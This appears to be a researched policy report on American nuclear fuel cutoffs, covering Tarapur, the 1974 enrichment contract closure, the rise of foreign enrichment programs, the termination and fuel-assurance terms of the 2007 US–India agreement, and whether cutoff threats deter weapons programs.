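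### Did it preserve safeguards?

The opposite view is that the United States showed India and others that refusing inspection had consequences, and still kept Tarapur's plutonium out of weapons. The evidence is stronger for the second claim. India is not known to have diverted any Tarapur fuel, and the material stayed under safeguards after both the cutoff and the expiry.

It is harder to credit the cutoff with this result. Carter had predicted that stopping supply would endanger safeguards, and the Reagan administration prevented a complete stop by arranging for France to supply fuel on the old terms. India therefore never had to choose between keeping its promises and running the station. The 1982 deal is better evidence of what continued supply can achieve than of what withholding it can.

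The closest thing to a test of how India would act without fuel came in 1993 and 1994, when French deliveries had stopped and India still accepted permanent safeguards. This is evidence against the American fear that India would end inspections as soon as supply failed. But India still wanted imported uranium, and no seller was likely to provide it for an uninspected reactor. By August 1994 India expected to buy fuel from another country and asked the IAEA to place that fuel under the new agreement. The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) records that the change took effect on September 12. The fuel came from China, which began deliveries in 1995 and did not yet belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

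The pressure failed to change India's nuclear policy. India did not accept full-scope safeguards in 1980, when a shipment depended on the outcome, or in 1993, by which time France and most other suppliers had adopted the American condition. The suppliers' agreement on that condition owed more to the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 than to Tarapur, so it does little to vindicate the 1978 Act. India could also still get fuel from other countries. China made its first deliveries in 1995, and India tested nuclear weapons three years later. In 2001 Russia sent more fuel for Tarapur, citing an exception for reactor safety in the suppliers' group's rules. Most other members objected, but Russia agreed to another sale in 2006.

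## Did unreliable American supply push partners to make their own fuel?

Unreliable American supply partly explains why partners made their own fuel. The European, Japanese and South African enrichment programs all began before 1974, when the United States first turned enrichment customers away, but American decisions from then on gave these programs more customers and stronger political support. Those decisions probably also helped start Argentina's program.

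### One seller

Around 1970, utilities outside the communist world could buy enrichment on a large scale only from the United States. France and Britain also enriched uranium, but GAO reported in 1975 that their plants could do little more than meet their own needs. The American share of the market was therefore close to 100 percent. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby 1979), a study for the Department of Energy, put it at about 90 percent even at the end of the decade.

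A customer normally delivered its own natural uranium and paid for enrichment in separative work units, which measure how much work a plant does to raise the share of uranium-235. A large reactor needs roughly 120,000 units a year. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law journal article, points out that the US government could set prices freely while it had no competitor. The government could also set the terms of sale, which it changed in 1973.

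Under the older contracts, the United States supplied whatever a particular reactor turned out to need, and the utility confirmed its delivery dates only six months ahead. From September 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the three American plants, offered only long-term fixed-commitment contracts. A utility now had to order its first load of fuel eight years before delivery and then commit to about ten years of reloads, with heavy penalties for postponing or canceling. These firm orders helped the AEC plan, but the utilities took on the risk that a reactor would be late, which was common.

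### The order book closes

The AEC gave utilities until June 30, 1974, to sign contracts if their reactors would need their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982. According to GAO, signed contracts and waiting requests by that date covered 364,000 megawatts of reactors, 44,000 more than the AEC thought it could supply even if it changed how it ran its plants to raise output. The AEC had already stopped signing contracts on June 9, except for those President Nixon had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran.

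The AEC later signed firm contracts for all 15 American requests still waiting but for only 33 of the 78 foreign ones. For the other 45, it offered conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved recycling plutonium as reactor fuel. US officials had told foreign governments that access would be first come, first served. Under that rule, one of the 15 American requests would not have received a firm contract, so the AEC took six firm contracts from Japan and gave one to Puerto Rico's water and power authority and the other five to France, West Germany and Spain.

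Nixon promised in August 1974 that the United States would fuel the 45 reactors "in any event". But the AEC announced that it would sign no more long-term contracts, because it expected private companies to build the next enrichment plant. No company had firmly committed to building it when GAO reported.

The shortage came largely from orders that exceeded what customers needed. In the meeting transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), Bill Voigt, the Department of Energy's head of uranium enrichment, attributed the closure to the AEC's legal obligation to contract only for what its three plants would be able to produce. He agreed with Commissioner Victor Gilinsky that it had been clear customers could not use the fuel as fast as they had ordered it. In 1975 the government let utilities postpone or cancel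 without charge. Foreign customers signed 27 of the conditional contracts, and by the end of 1977 they had dropped all but two, both South Korean.

The order book stayed closed until 1978, which damaged confidence in American supply even though the closure had nothing to do with proliferation. The Office of the Historian's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, a government study from late 1974, warned that the "contracting gap" was leading foreign customers to look for other suppliers or expand their own programs.

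### Plutonium and new conditions

Other changes followed from India's 1974 test and from French and German plans to sell reprocessing and enrichment plants. In October 1976, President Ford said the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as a necessary step and would go ahead with it only if the benefits outweighed the proliferation risks. In April 1977, President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely. He said he would not try to make countries with reprocessing plants give them up, and he promised more enrichment capacity and new contracts. Neff and Jacoby found that foreign officials often took his statement as an attempt to stop reprocessing everywhere.

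Many of those officials had planned for plutonium to replace much of their imported uranium. Carter was asking them to rely on American fuel for longer, just after the United States had refused to sell them more. The 1978 Act then required the US government to seek new terms in agreements it had already signed. According to Neff and Jacoby, Spain and Yugoslavia took the demand to renegotiate as another sign of unreliability.

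Canada also caused some of the mistrust of foreign fuel in these years. In 1977 it stopped uranium exports to Japan, Switzerland and the Euratom countries because they had not accepted its new safeguards terms. It had relaxed the embargo by early 1978.

### What the partners built

| Program | Began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco (Britain, Netherlands, West Germany) | 1970 | First commercial deliveries in 1976 |
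| South African enrichment | Announced in 1970 | First stages of a pilot plant running in 1974 |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | Construction began in 1971 | Started up in 1977 |
| Eurodif (France, Belgium, Italy, Spain, Iran) | 1972 | First deliveries in 1979; about 10.8 million units a year at full capacity |
| Japanese centrifuge enrichment | National project from 1972 | Pilot plant in 1979; commercial plant in 1992 |
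| German–Brazilian agreement | 1975 | One of eight planned reactors completed; enrichment process abandoned |
| Argentine enrichment | 1978 | Announced in 1983 |

Urenco's partners built centrifuge plants in Britain and the Netherlands, and later in Germany. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, the older method that the American plants used, at a single site in France. The site was designed to reach about half of American capacity within a few years, far more than some of Eurodif's owners needed. Neff and Jacoby calculated that Italy's quarter share could have fueled 23,000 megawatts of reactors, when Italy would have at most 4,000 by the mid-1980s.

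A share in Eurodif did not give a partner control over its fuel. France kept the enrichment technology to itself. Iran lent the project about a billion dollars in the 1970s and held an indirect stake of around 10 percent, but France refused to deliver enriched uranium to it after the revolution.

European utilities also began signing enrichment contracts with the Soviet Union's export agency in 1970, for delivery between 1974 and 1990. West Germany bought the most. By 1979 the Soviet Union was supplying Europe with about 3 million units a year, at about 5 percent below the American price.

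Japan stayed closer to the United States. It bought $321 million of American enrichment in special advance sales in fiscal years 1973 and 1974, and it asked for 27 of the long-term contracts before the 1974 deadline. Its main conflict with Washington was over reprocessing. The Tokai plant was ready to start in 1977 but needed American consent to reprocess American fuel. That September, after months of talks, the two governments agreed that the plant could process up to 99 tonnes over two years, although it had been designed for about 200 tonnes a year.

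Japan's commercial enrichment plant, at Rokkasho, reached a capacity of about a million units of enrichment work a year in the late 1990s, enough for eight or nine large reactors. Japan then had more than fifty reactors, so it still bought most of its enrichment abroad. Construction of a much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho began in 1993, but the plant had not opened by 2025.

### The German–Brazilian deal

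The closed order book affected Brazil directly, because the AEC had made its contracts for two planned Brazilian reactors conditional. In June 1975, Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany that covered up to eight reactors, uranium mining, an industrial-scale enrichment plant, a fuel factory and a pilot reprocessing plant. American companies could not match this offer because US policy barred them from exporting enrichment or reprocessing plants.

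The timing makes the American refusal a plausible cause, but Brazil had wanted its own enrichment for much longer. It tried to buy German centrifuges in the early 1950s, about twenty years before the United States closed its order book. West Germany needed export orders for its reactor industry and wanted access to Brazilian uranium. A firm American fuel contract would have removed one of Brazil's reasons for signing, but it would not have given Brazil the enrichment technology it wanted.

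The deal produced much less than planned. Germany supplied a process that separates uranium isotopes by forcing uranium gas through curved nozzles, but it never worked commercially. Brazil eventually enriched uranium with centrifuges that its navy had developed in a separate program, which the government revealed in 1987.

### South Africa

The United States agreed in 1957 to supply South Africa with the Safari-1 research reactor and its highly enriched fuel. The reactor started up in 1965. In the 1970s South Africa built a pilot enrichment plant and refused to let inspectors in. According to the Wilson Center's *Advance Warning*, members of Congress then objected to further fuel shipments, but the Ford administration defended the shipments.

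Washington was withholding the fuel before the 1978 Act required it to. In August 1977, NZPA's *U.S. delays shipment of uranium to S. Africa* reported, citing South African sources, that the State Department was delaying a license for 26 kilograms of uranium because it wanted fuller cooperation on non-proliferation. South Africa never got that shipment. It ran the reactor at reduced power to save fuel, and from about 1981 used its own uranium, enriched to 45 percent. South Africa had taken roughly five years to replace the American supply.

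Koeberg, South Africa's nuclear power station, was a larger commercial loss for the United States. General Electric bid lowest for the reactors, but South Africa chose a French consortium in 1976. Neff and Jacoby suggest this may have been partly because General Electric had difficulty guaranteeing parts and fuel under American licensing rules. The United States still had a contract to enrich Koeberg's uranium. According to *The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Africa*, it had agreed to continue deliveries for 25 years after the planned start in 1982.

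From 1980 the full-scope safeguards rule blocked this fuel. An options paper at the National Security Archive shows that American officials considered accepting French fuel for the first load if South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa did not join until 1991. In 1981 its utility instead bought enriched uranium in Europe, including some intended for a Swiss reactor at Kaiseraugst that was never built. American brokers helped arrange the purchase, and a French company made the fuel assemblies.

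The first Koeberg reactor began supplying electricity in April 1984, about two years late. The fuel dispute was probably not the main cause of the delay, since South Africa had found replacement uranium by 1981, and saboteurs from the African National Congress bombed the plant in December 1982. In the late 1980s South Africa began enriching its own fuel for Koeberg.

These cutoffs can't explain why South Africa started enriching uranium, because it had already announced the program in 1970. They did give the program a civilian customer, the Safari-1 reactor. The pilot plant that made Safari-1's fuel also made the uranium for South Africa's nuclear weapons.

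### Brazil and Argentina

The American company Westinghouse supplied Brazil's first power reactor, Angra-1, and the United States supplied its first load of fuel. Brazil refused full-scope safeguards, so American law blocked further fuel exports for the reactor. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to let Brazil buy fuel elsewhere without paying penalties under its American enrichment contract, and Brazil turned to Urenco. Angra-1 did not start up until 1982 and was then often shut for repairs, so Brazil had a new supplier before it needed more fuel. In 1982 the administration similarly helped India switch to French fuel for Tarapur.

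Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium, so a cutoff of enriched uranium could not affect them. It did affect research reactors, including one Argentina was building for Peru, for which it wanted more highly enriched American uranium. The United States stopped supplying Argentina with enriched uranium in the late 1970s because Argentina, too, refused full-scope safeguards. The Soviet Union provided some in the early 1980s.

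In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran its nuclear program, said Argentina had begun the work in 1978 because the United States had cut off its fuel. He had a motive to blame Washington, since he was explaining a secret plant to alarmed neighbors. His government also wanted technical independence for its own sake. But the dates fit his account better than they fit any similar claim about Europe, Japan or South Africa. The plant enriched little uranium and closed within a few years, though the Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that Argentina was bringing it back into service.

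### How much was America's fault?

The European projects had strong motives of their own, which Neff and Jacoby trace to the late 1960s, when German and French companies were starting to compete with American ones for reactor sales. A German company could offer a reactor, but its customer had to buy the fuel from the United States government. Europe's nuclear industry association began planning alternatives in 1968. The Europeans feared depending on the United States before it had let any of these customers down.

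GAO's account of early 1974 also makes it hard to treat the closure as the cause. In March, the AEC's Brussels office reported little European interest in American contracts, partly because utilities expected to buy from Eurodif and Urenco. By the end of June, European utilities had made 33 requests. Urenco's schedule was slipping, and after the oil crisis France planned more reactors than its share of Eurodif could supply. The Europeans were already building their own plants and wanted American fuel in case those plants were late or too small. Within weeks of the closure, a British minister told Parliament of a European Community resolution on enrichment capacity, but he described it as the result of extensive earlier talks (Hansard, 1974).

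Some decision makers cited American conduct. In March 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began reviewing sensitive exports more closely, which delayed licenses. West Germany's research minister called this an "export ban" and said it showed the need to be "as independent as possible" from foreign energy. Germany had joined Urenco five years earlier, so his remark is better evidence of why he kept supporting the project, or how he defended it in public, than of why Germany joined.

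Customers' choices are stronger evidence, because switching suppliers cost them money. Voigt told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in July 1979 that since June 1978 utilities had ended American contracts worth about $1 billion, covering six German reactors and one Spanish one. The Germans went to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif, which charged $20 to $30 more per unit than the American price of $88.65. Voigt, who had spoken to the utilities, said they were worried about getting their fuel out of the United States. One executive said he could be sued or even imprisoned if his company failed to produce electricity.

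At 120,000 units a year, the higher price would have cost a large reactor about $2.4 million to $3.6 million annually. A utility could reasonably have paid that to protect a plant worth hundreds of millions. But Voigt also accepted that the German government had pressed utilities to use Urenco, which needed the orders, and Spain was a part owner of Eurodif. Another 1979 paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed four lost German and Spanish contracts that were for reactors the customers had canceled or delayed. Voigt expected that the owners of as many as 15 more reactors in the United States might drop their contracts, though they needed no export license. Some of the lost business therefore came from falling demand for nuclear power everywhere.

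### Was supply reliable for partners that accepted the conditions?

Defenders of the American record could point out that South Africa, Brazil, Argentina and India lost their fuel because they refused full-scope safeguards. Countries that accepted them usually got their shipments. Gilinsky said in 1979 that European license applications had "the smoothest sailing" and that the commissioners no longer saw them. In February 1979, Neff and Jacoby found that the decade's supply problems had not interrupted nuclear power generation anywhere, although Tarapur was already running below capacity for lack of fuel.

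Partners that accepted the conditions still had two complaints. The United States had stopped taking new orders, even from customers in good standing, and in 1978 it halted exports to Euratom for about three months over terms Congress had just written. Neither lasted long enough to shut down a power station. But a utility signed its enrichment contract six to ten years before the first fuel delivery, and it needed to know what American law would require by then. When Voigt asked for export licenses covering five years of deliveries, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff replied that they could not promise licenses far ahead.

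Unreliable American supply has also outlasted the disputes of the 1970s. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and has accepted full-scope safeguards since 1991, but its cooperation agreement with the United States expired in December 2022 before the two governments had replaced it. Polity's *DMRE promises urgency as Koeberg seeks to secure ongoing supply* (2023) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then withdrew Westinghouse's authorization to supply Koeberg. South Africa had done nothing to provoke this except share responsibility for the late renewal.

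### The American share since then

The United States held about 90 percent of the non-communist market in 1979 and 7 percent of world enrichment capacity in 2014. Fuel cutoffs can explain only a small part of that fall. The American diffusion plants used far more electricity than centrifuges did, and the government failed for decades to replace them. Nephew (2020), in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, similarly concluded that non-proliferation rules hindered US nuclear exports in general but did not cause their decline.

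Diplomacy with Russia also reduced the pressure to build new enrichment plants. From 1993 the United States bought uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons, diluted to reactor grade. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* describes how USEC, which had taken over the government's plants, failed to develop a successor technology, closed the plants and went bankrupt. When the weapons uranium ran out, American utilities bought newly enriched uranium from Russia's state company, which has about 40 percent of the world market.

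In 2025 the only large enrichment plant in the United States was still Urenco's in New Mexico, which had a little under a tenth of world capacity. American plants provided less than a third of the enrichment that US utilities bought in 2023, and Russia provided about a quarter. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027, because utilities could not replace it immediately. Russia responded with export restrictions that November. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand domestic enrichment, but new plants will take years to build. Until then, the United States will depend heavily on Urenco and other foreign-owned suppliers to fuel its own reactors, and it has little enrichment to withhold from other countries.

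## How were termination and fuel supply settled in the 2007 agreement with India?

India and the United States settled termination and fuel supply with wording that each government could present at home as a success. The agreement lets either government end cooperation and demand its goods back. It includes American assurances about fuel supply, which President Bush told Congress were not legally binding. The agreement does not mention nuclear tests, but US law ends exports once the president determines that India has conducted another one.

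### What each government needed

In July 2005, Bush promised India full civil nuclear cooperation. India agreed in March 2006 to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The inspections were to be permanent, so if foreign fuel stopped, India could be left with reactors it could neither run nor use for its weapons program. After the experience at Tarapur, Indian negotiators wanted fuel assurances that lasted as long as the reactors.

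India also refused to promise never to test nuclear weapons again. It had observed a voluntary moratorium since 1998, but Manish Tiwari, a spokesman for the governing Congress Party, said in September 2008 that India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its national interest required it.

The Bush administration could not promise to keep trading after an Indian nuclear test because of Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act. It also needed a right to demand the return of nuclear exports that would satisfy Section 123. In exchange, it hoped for reactor sales, and India's foreign secretary wrote in September 2008 that India intended to discuss at least 10,000 megawatts of new plants with American companies.

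Until July 2008, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's coalition depended on communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal. An explicit ban on nuclear tests could have brought down his government, while the U.S. Congress would probably have rejected an explicit promise of fuel after a test.

### What the Hyde Act waived

The Hyde Act, which Congress passed in December 2006, let the president waive particular legal bars once India and the IAEA had taken certain steps (U.S. Code, *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). President Bush waived them in September 2008.

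| Legal requirement or bar | Under the Hyde Act | If the president determines that India has tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scope safeguards as a term of the agreement (Section 123) | President may exempt the agreement | The determination supporting the exemption lapses |
| Full-scope safeguards as a condition of exports (Section 128) | President may waive | The bar returns |
| Cutoff for continuing weapons work (Section 129) | President may waive | The waiver lapses |
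| Cutoff for conduct before July 18, 2005, including the 1998 tests (Section 129) | President may waive | The waiver lapses |
| Cutoff for a new test (Section 129) | Unchanged | Exports stop |
| US right of return after a test (Section 123) | Unchanged | The United States may demand its goods |

Most of the last column follows from one sentence in the same title of the U.S. Code, under which the Hyde Act determination and waivers "shall cease to be effective" if the president determines that India has tested a nuclear device since December 18, 2006. India would therefore face two bars after a test, and a president who waived the Section 129 cutoff would still need a separate waiver of Section 128.

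Congress also added a trigger that applies only to India. Nuclear exports must end if any Indian person or company makes a significant transfer of nuclear goods or missile technology that breaks international export guidelines. The president can allow exports to continue on the same grounds as in Section 129. He can also excuse a transfer made without the Indian government's knowledge, if that government did not control the seller and is taking action against the seller.

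Two policy statements in the act, recorded in the U.S. Code, dealt directly with India's wish for secure fuel. Under the first, any fuel reserve should be "commensurate with reasonable reactor operating requirements". Under the second, if the United States cuts off nuclear exports to a country, it should try to stop other suppliers from replacing them. In 1982 the Reagan administration had done the opposite by arranging for France to supply fuel to Tarapur.

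### What the fuel assurances promise

The two governments finished negotiating in July 2007 and signed the *Agreement for Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* on October 10, 2008. Article 5.6 contains the fuel assurances. The United States undertakes to help India get access to the international fuel market, and to do four further things:

- include the assurances in the agreement itself;
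- join India in seeking a fuel-supply agreement with the IAEA;
- support an Indian effort to build up a strategic fuel reserve;
- if supply is disrupted anyway, convene with India a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it.

In the 2007 agreement, the United States did not promise to sell India fuel, although it had made that promise for the Tarapur plant in 1963. The Congressional Research Service describes the 1963 guarantee as an anomaly among American agreements. In 2007 India settled for help in buying fuel from many sellers. That was probably the better deal for India, since the 1963 promise had not kept American fuel coming.

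The agreement describes a fuel reserve to guard against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors", which could mean enough fuel for a reactor's whole life or a smaller stock that India replenishes throughout that life. For a large reactor that uses 20 tonnes of fuel a year, a 60-year supply would be 1,200 tonnes and a two-year supply only 40. Congress's standard of reasonable operating requirements fits the smaller figure much better, but neither the agreement nor that standard gives a number.

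Article 5.6 also ties fuel to inspection. India agrees to permanent safeguards on its civilian facilities, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA is to provide for "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel stops. Nobody has defined these measures. Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, called them "unspecified sovereign actions". Critics feared that India would claim a right to withdraw reactors or fuel from inspection. The State Department maintained that the measures could not weaken safeguards on American goods. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, held that the specific termination clauses in India's safeguards agreement overrode its general language.

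If the cooperation agreement ends, the paragraph on corrective measures and permanent safeguards stays in force, so India would still have to accept inspection. The American fuel assurances would lapse, and the United States would no longer have to help India find fuel.

### How Article 14 works

Either government can terminate the agreement by giving one year's written notice with its reasons, and can withdraw the notice before the year is up. The two governments must consult promptly. The government that wants to terminate can stop cooperating before the year ends if it decides that they cannot reach an acceptable solution.

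The governments also agree to consider whether the events behind the dispute arose from a "serious concern about a changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. If Pakistan or China tested a bomb and India followed, India could cite this clause. The clause would not stop the United States from ending cooperation, because it only requires the governments to consider the circumstances.

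An Indian nuclear test might not violate the agreement. India promises not to use American goods in nuclear explosives, but the agreement does not restrict its uninspected military program, so testing a bomb made from India's own plutonium would not break any express term. The United States could still terminate the agreement, because termination does not require a violation.

If the United States alleged a violation, Article 14 would give India more protection than Section 129 does. The governments would consider whether the violation was inadvertent, and could treat it as material only if it was material under the international law of treaties. For a breach of safeguards, a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's board would be a "crucial factor", whereas under Section 129 the president can act without such a finding.

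Once cooperation stops, either government may demand the return of nuclear material, equipment and components supplied under the agreement, and of plutonium made with them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*, India fought against the usual return provision. The result is broader in one respect, because any end to cooperation is enough, whether or not India has tested. But the procedure is much harder to complete:

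- the demand must list the items and reach the other government on or before the date the agreement terminates;
- before anything leaves, the two governments must consult, with special attention to keeping reactors running;
- they must agree on the method, the quantities and the amount of compensation;
- the government making the demand must pay fair market value and the costs of removal before it takes the goods.

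Under the 2018 agreement with Britain, payment comes after removal and covers only market value. India is paid before removal, and could argue that the costs of removal include replacing the lost electricity. Because both governments have to agree on the amount, India could also delay a return by rejecting every offer.

### Which promises were binding?

In October 2007 the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent the State Department a long list of questions about the agreement. The department answered in January 2008 and asked the committee to keep the answers confidential. Howard Berman, the committee's chairman, released them on September 2, 2008, two days before the Nuclear Suppliers Group met to consider exempting India from its rules.

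Kessler (2008), in *In Secret Letter, Tough*, reported that the 26-page letter answered 45 questions. According to the letter, the United States could end cooperation immediately and at its own discretion, and the fuel assurances were a commitment by Bush with no legal force. Klug (2008), in *US would stop nuke trade if India tests bomb*, reported that the assurances covered disruptions "through no fault of India's own". Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball (2008), in *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions*, highlighted the answer that the United States could stop fuel deliveries and ask for unused fuel back if India tested a bomb.

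Indian leaders had given a different impression. In *Bush administration's answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal*, Chellaney (2008) contrasted the letter with Singh's assurance to parliament in August 2007 that the agreement contained detailed fuel guarantees, and with a later government claim that the agreement overrode the Hyde Act. Chellaney opposed the deal, but official documents support part of his account. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008), India's Ministry of External Affairs answered a question about fuel after termination by citing the assurances and India's right to take corrective measures. It did not mention that the assurances end when the agreement does.

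The American ambassador, David Mulford, denied any conflict. In Rediff's *Fuel supplies will be governed by 123 agreement* (2008), he said the letter contained nothing new to the Indian government. If so, Indian ministers already knew the American position when they described the guarantees to the public.

Varadarajan (2008) argued that Article 5.6 covers every disruption of supply, including one that follows a nuclear test. His reading fits the text better than the State Department's, which adds an exception for tests. Article 5.6 refers to "a disruption of fuel supplies" without limiting the cause, and Article 14 says that its provisions on return are not meant to reduce India's rights under Article 5.6.

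Even if India won that argument, it would not get much fuel, because the United States would owe it at most a meeting of friendly suppliers and support for a reserve. Bush told Congress that even these assurances were not legally binding, and the State Department avoided questions about his memorandum, as Rediff's *N-deal* (2008) reported. His position is easier to defend for a phrase such as "is willing to" than for the plainer "will support", which the agreement uses for an Indian reserve.

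Congress then endorsed the administration's interpretation of the agreement in law. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, and Bush signed the approval act, Public Law 110-369, on October 8, 2008. The act declares that the agreement has the meaning given in the "authoritative representations" that the president and his officials made to Congress before September 20. Berman put the State Department's answers in the Congressional Record and described them as key parts of those representations. The act also provides that nothing in the agreement supersedes the Hyde Act or the Atomic Energy Act, and it repeats the policy of discouraging other countries from supplying India after an American cutoff.

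Congress cannot decide by itself what India agreed to. The agreement provides only for negotiation, but if an international tribunal did hear a dispute, it would look at the text and at what both governments intended. Still, India signed two days after the approval act became law and more than five weeks after the answers became public. The Hyde Act was almost two years old by then, so a future Indian government could not say that Congress had changed the rules midway, as India's foreign minister could argue in 1982, fifteen years into the Tarapur agreement.

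### What would happen if India tested?

Suppose in the late 2030s India runs one 1,000-megawatt American reactor and has a year's supply of unused fuel in storage. On March 1, India tests a bomb made from its own plutonium.

The explosion does not automatically stop exports, because the Section 129 cutoff and the lapse of the Hyde Act waivers both require a presidential determination. If the president makes one on March 3, as quickly as Clinton acted in 1998, nuclear exports stop under Section 129 and the Section 128 bar returns. The president could also impose the wider sanctions that Clinton used.

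Ending cooperation under the agreement takes longer. On March 4 the president sends written notice of termination, and the two governments meet. The agreement does not require trade to continue during the one-year notice period, though some Indian officials regarded that year as a cooling-off period. It also sets no minimum length for the talks, so after one failed meeting in mid-March, the president could decide that no solution was possible and end cooperation.

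For those two weeks, American law would forbid exports while the agreement still called for cooperation. India could complain of a breach, and the United States would cite the article that makes cooperation subject to each country's laws and license requirements. The gap would hardly matter to a reactor that is refueled once a year or less often.

The president has until March 4 of the following year to demand the goods back. He could list the unused fuel, the spent fuel and the plutonium in it, the reactor vessel and the coolant pumps. But he would have to choose carefully, because the costs differ greatly. If the unused fuel weighs 20 tonnes and is worth $3,000 a kilogram, buying it back would cost $60 million. A working reactor would cost billions. If it ran 85 percent of the time, it would also produce about 7.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $370 million a year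 to replace at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The Hyde Act also complicates the return of spent fuel. It requires a special congressional review before spent fuel from India's civilian reactors can come to the United States, so a president could exercise the right of return and then face opposition in Congress to accepting the fuel.

India's best defense would be delay. Under Article 14, all obligations except those in the surviving articles "shall cease to apply" to nuclear items still in the country when the agreement terminates. If the two governments were still arguing about compensation on March 4, India could claim that it no longer had to hand anything over. The United States would answer that its demand remained valid because it had arrived in time. The text does not settle this, so a president who wanted the fuel would do better to set a later termination date or withdraw the notice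 and issue a new one.

Safeguards would continue on everything left behind. If the IAEA could no longer apply them, the governments "should consult and agree" on other verification. This is weaker than the British agreement, which gives the United States a right to send its own inspectors. A separate 2010 arrangement also lets Washington suspend India's permission to reprocess American fuel. Chellaney points out that it commits the United States only to discuss compensation for a suspension, while India's duties continue.

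The unused fuel in storage and the fuel already in the core might keep the reactor running for two or three years. By then India would need another maker's assemblies, which could take about that long to develop and license. India's other reactors would be less exposed. Most run on natural uranium, which India mines and can also buy from countries such as Kazakhstan and Canada. Russia supplies the enriched fuel for the reactors it built at Kudankulam, and an agreement initialed in December 2009 would require it to continue even if the agreement ended.

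American diplomats would have to persuade these governments to stop supplying India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in September 2008 without making an end to testing an explicit condition. In *Minding the Gaps*, Squassoni (2008) had urged the group to require a cutoff after a test, not just consultations, but the group chose consultations. The group can agree to halt supply only by consensus, so Russia alone could block a collective halt. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", but it spoke only for itself and sells India no reactor fuel.

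The United States would also be in an awkward position with the other suppliers, because Article 5.6 calls on it to gather friendly governments to restore India's fuel supply, while American law sets a policy of asking the same governments to withhold fuel. India could find fuel elsewhere, so its lasting losses after a nuclear test would more likely be American technology, credit and political support.

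### What does India hold in 2026?

India holds very little, perhaps nothing, that the United States could demand back under this agreement. President Obama did not make the last certification needed for export licenses until February 2010. That August, India's parliament passed a law that exposed reactor suppliers, as well as operators, to claims after an accident. American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India by June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, although Westinghouse had just agreed to negotiate a contract for preliminary work. India replaced the liability law in December 2025, too late for an American company to have built a reactor by 2026.

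India's main American nuclear goods are therefore still the two General Electric reactors at Tarapur and the spent fuel from American deliveries. The United States supplied the reactors and the fuel under the 1963 agreement. The right of return in the 2007 agreement covers goods "transferred under this Agreement", so on its wording it does not cover them.

Small shipments are harder to rule out, because the agreement counts items such as zirconium tubing and coolant pumps as equipment. The Hyde Act requires the president to send Congress an annual list of nuclear export licenses for India, including the buyer and site for each, but there appears to be no published inventory that adds these up. Still, without an American reactor that needs refueling, a cutoff in 2026 would deprive India of future plants but hardly affect its present electricity supply.

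## Do threatened cutoffs deter nuclear weapons programs?

Threats to cut off nuclear supply probably helped stop weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan. But American officials were also threatening larger losses, and there is no documented case of a government giving up a weapons program because of a nuclear cutoff alone. The lack of such a case is weaker evidence against cutoffs than it seems, because a government that gives in to the threat avoids the cutoff.

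### Why punished countries are a misleading sample

Suppose twenty governments would start a nuclear weapons program if they faced no penalty. Twelve depend heavily on the United States and eight hardly at all. Congress then passes a law that penalizes any country with such a program. Ten of the twelve dependent governments decide that a bomb isn't worth the penalty. The other two go ahead because they expect to keep their programs secret, and the eight less dependent governments go ahead because they have little to lose. The United States catches and punishes all ten that went ahead, and one of the two dependent governments gives up its program.

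The law stopped eleven of twenty nuclear weapons programs, ten of them before they began. Those ten countries were never punished, so a study of only the punished countries would count one success in ten.

But a nearly useless law could produce the same record. If only ten governments had ever wanted a bomb, there would still be ten programs, ten punishments and one success, but the law would have stopped one program instead of eleven. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to compare how often dependent and independent countries started programs before and after the law. If the law deterred anyone, starts should fall among the dependent countries and stay about the same among the rest.

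Political scientists call this a selection effect, and it applies to all kinds of economic sanctions. Nooruddin (2002) found that the unmeasured factors that led governments to impose sanctions also made those sanctions less likely to succeed.

### Miller's evidence

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons programs in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argued that since the late 1970s American sanctions have mostly failed against existing programs but have deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting new ones. He developed the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*.

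He studied whether countries around the world began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000. He measured each country's dependence on the United States by their trade, the economic and military aid it received, and the number of American troops on its territory. He compared the years before and after 1976, when Congress first passed a law that threatened to penalize countries for acquiring the technology for a bomb.

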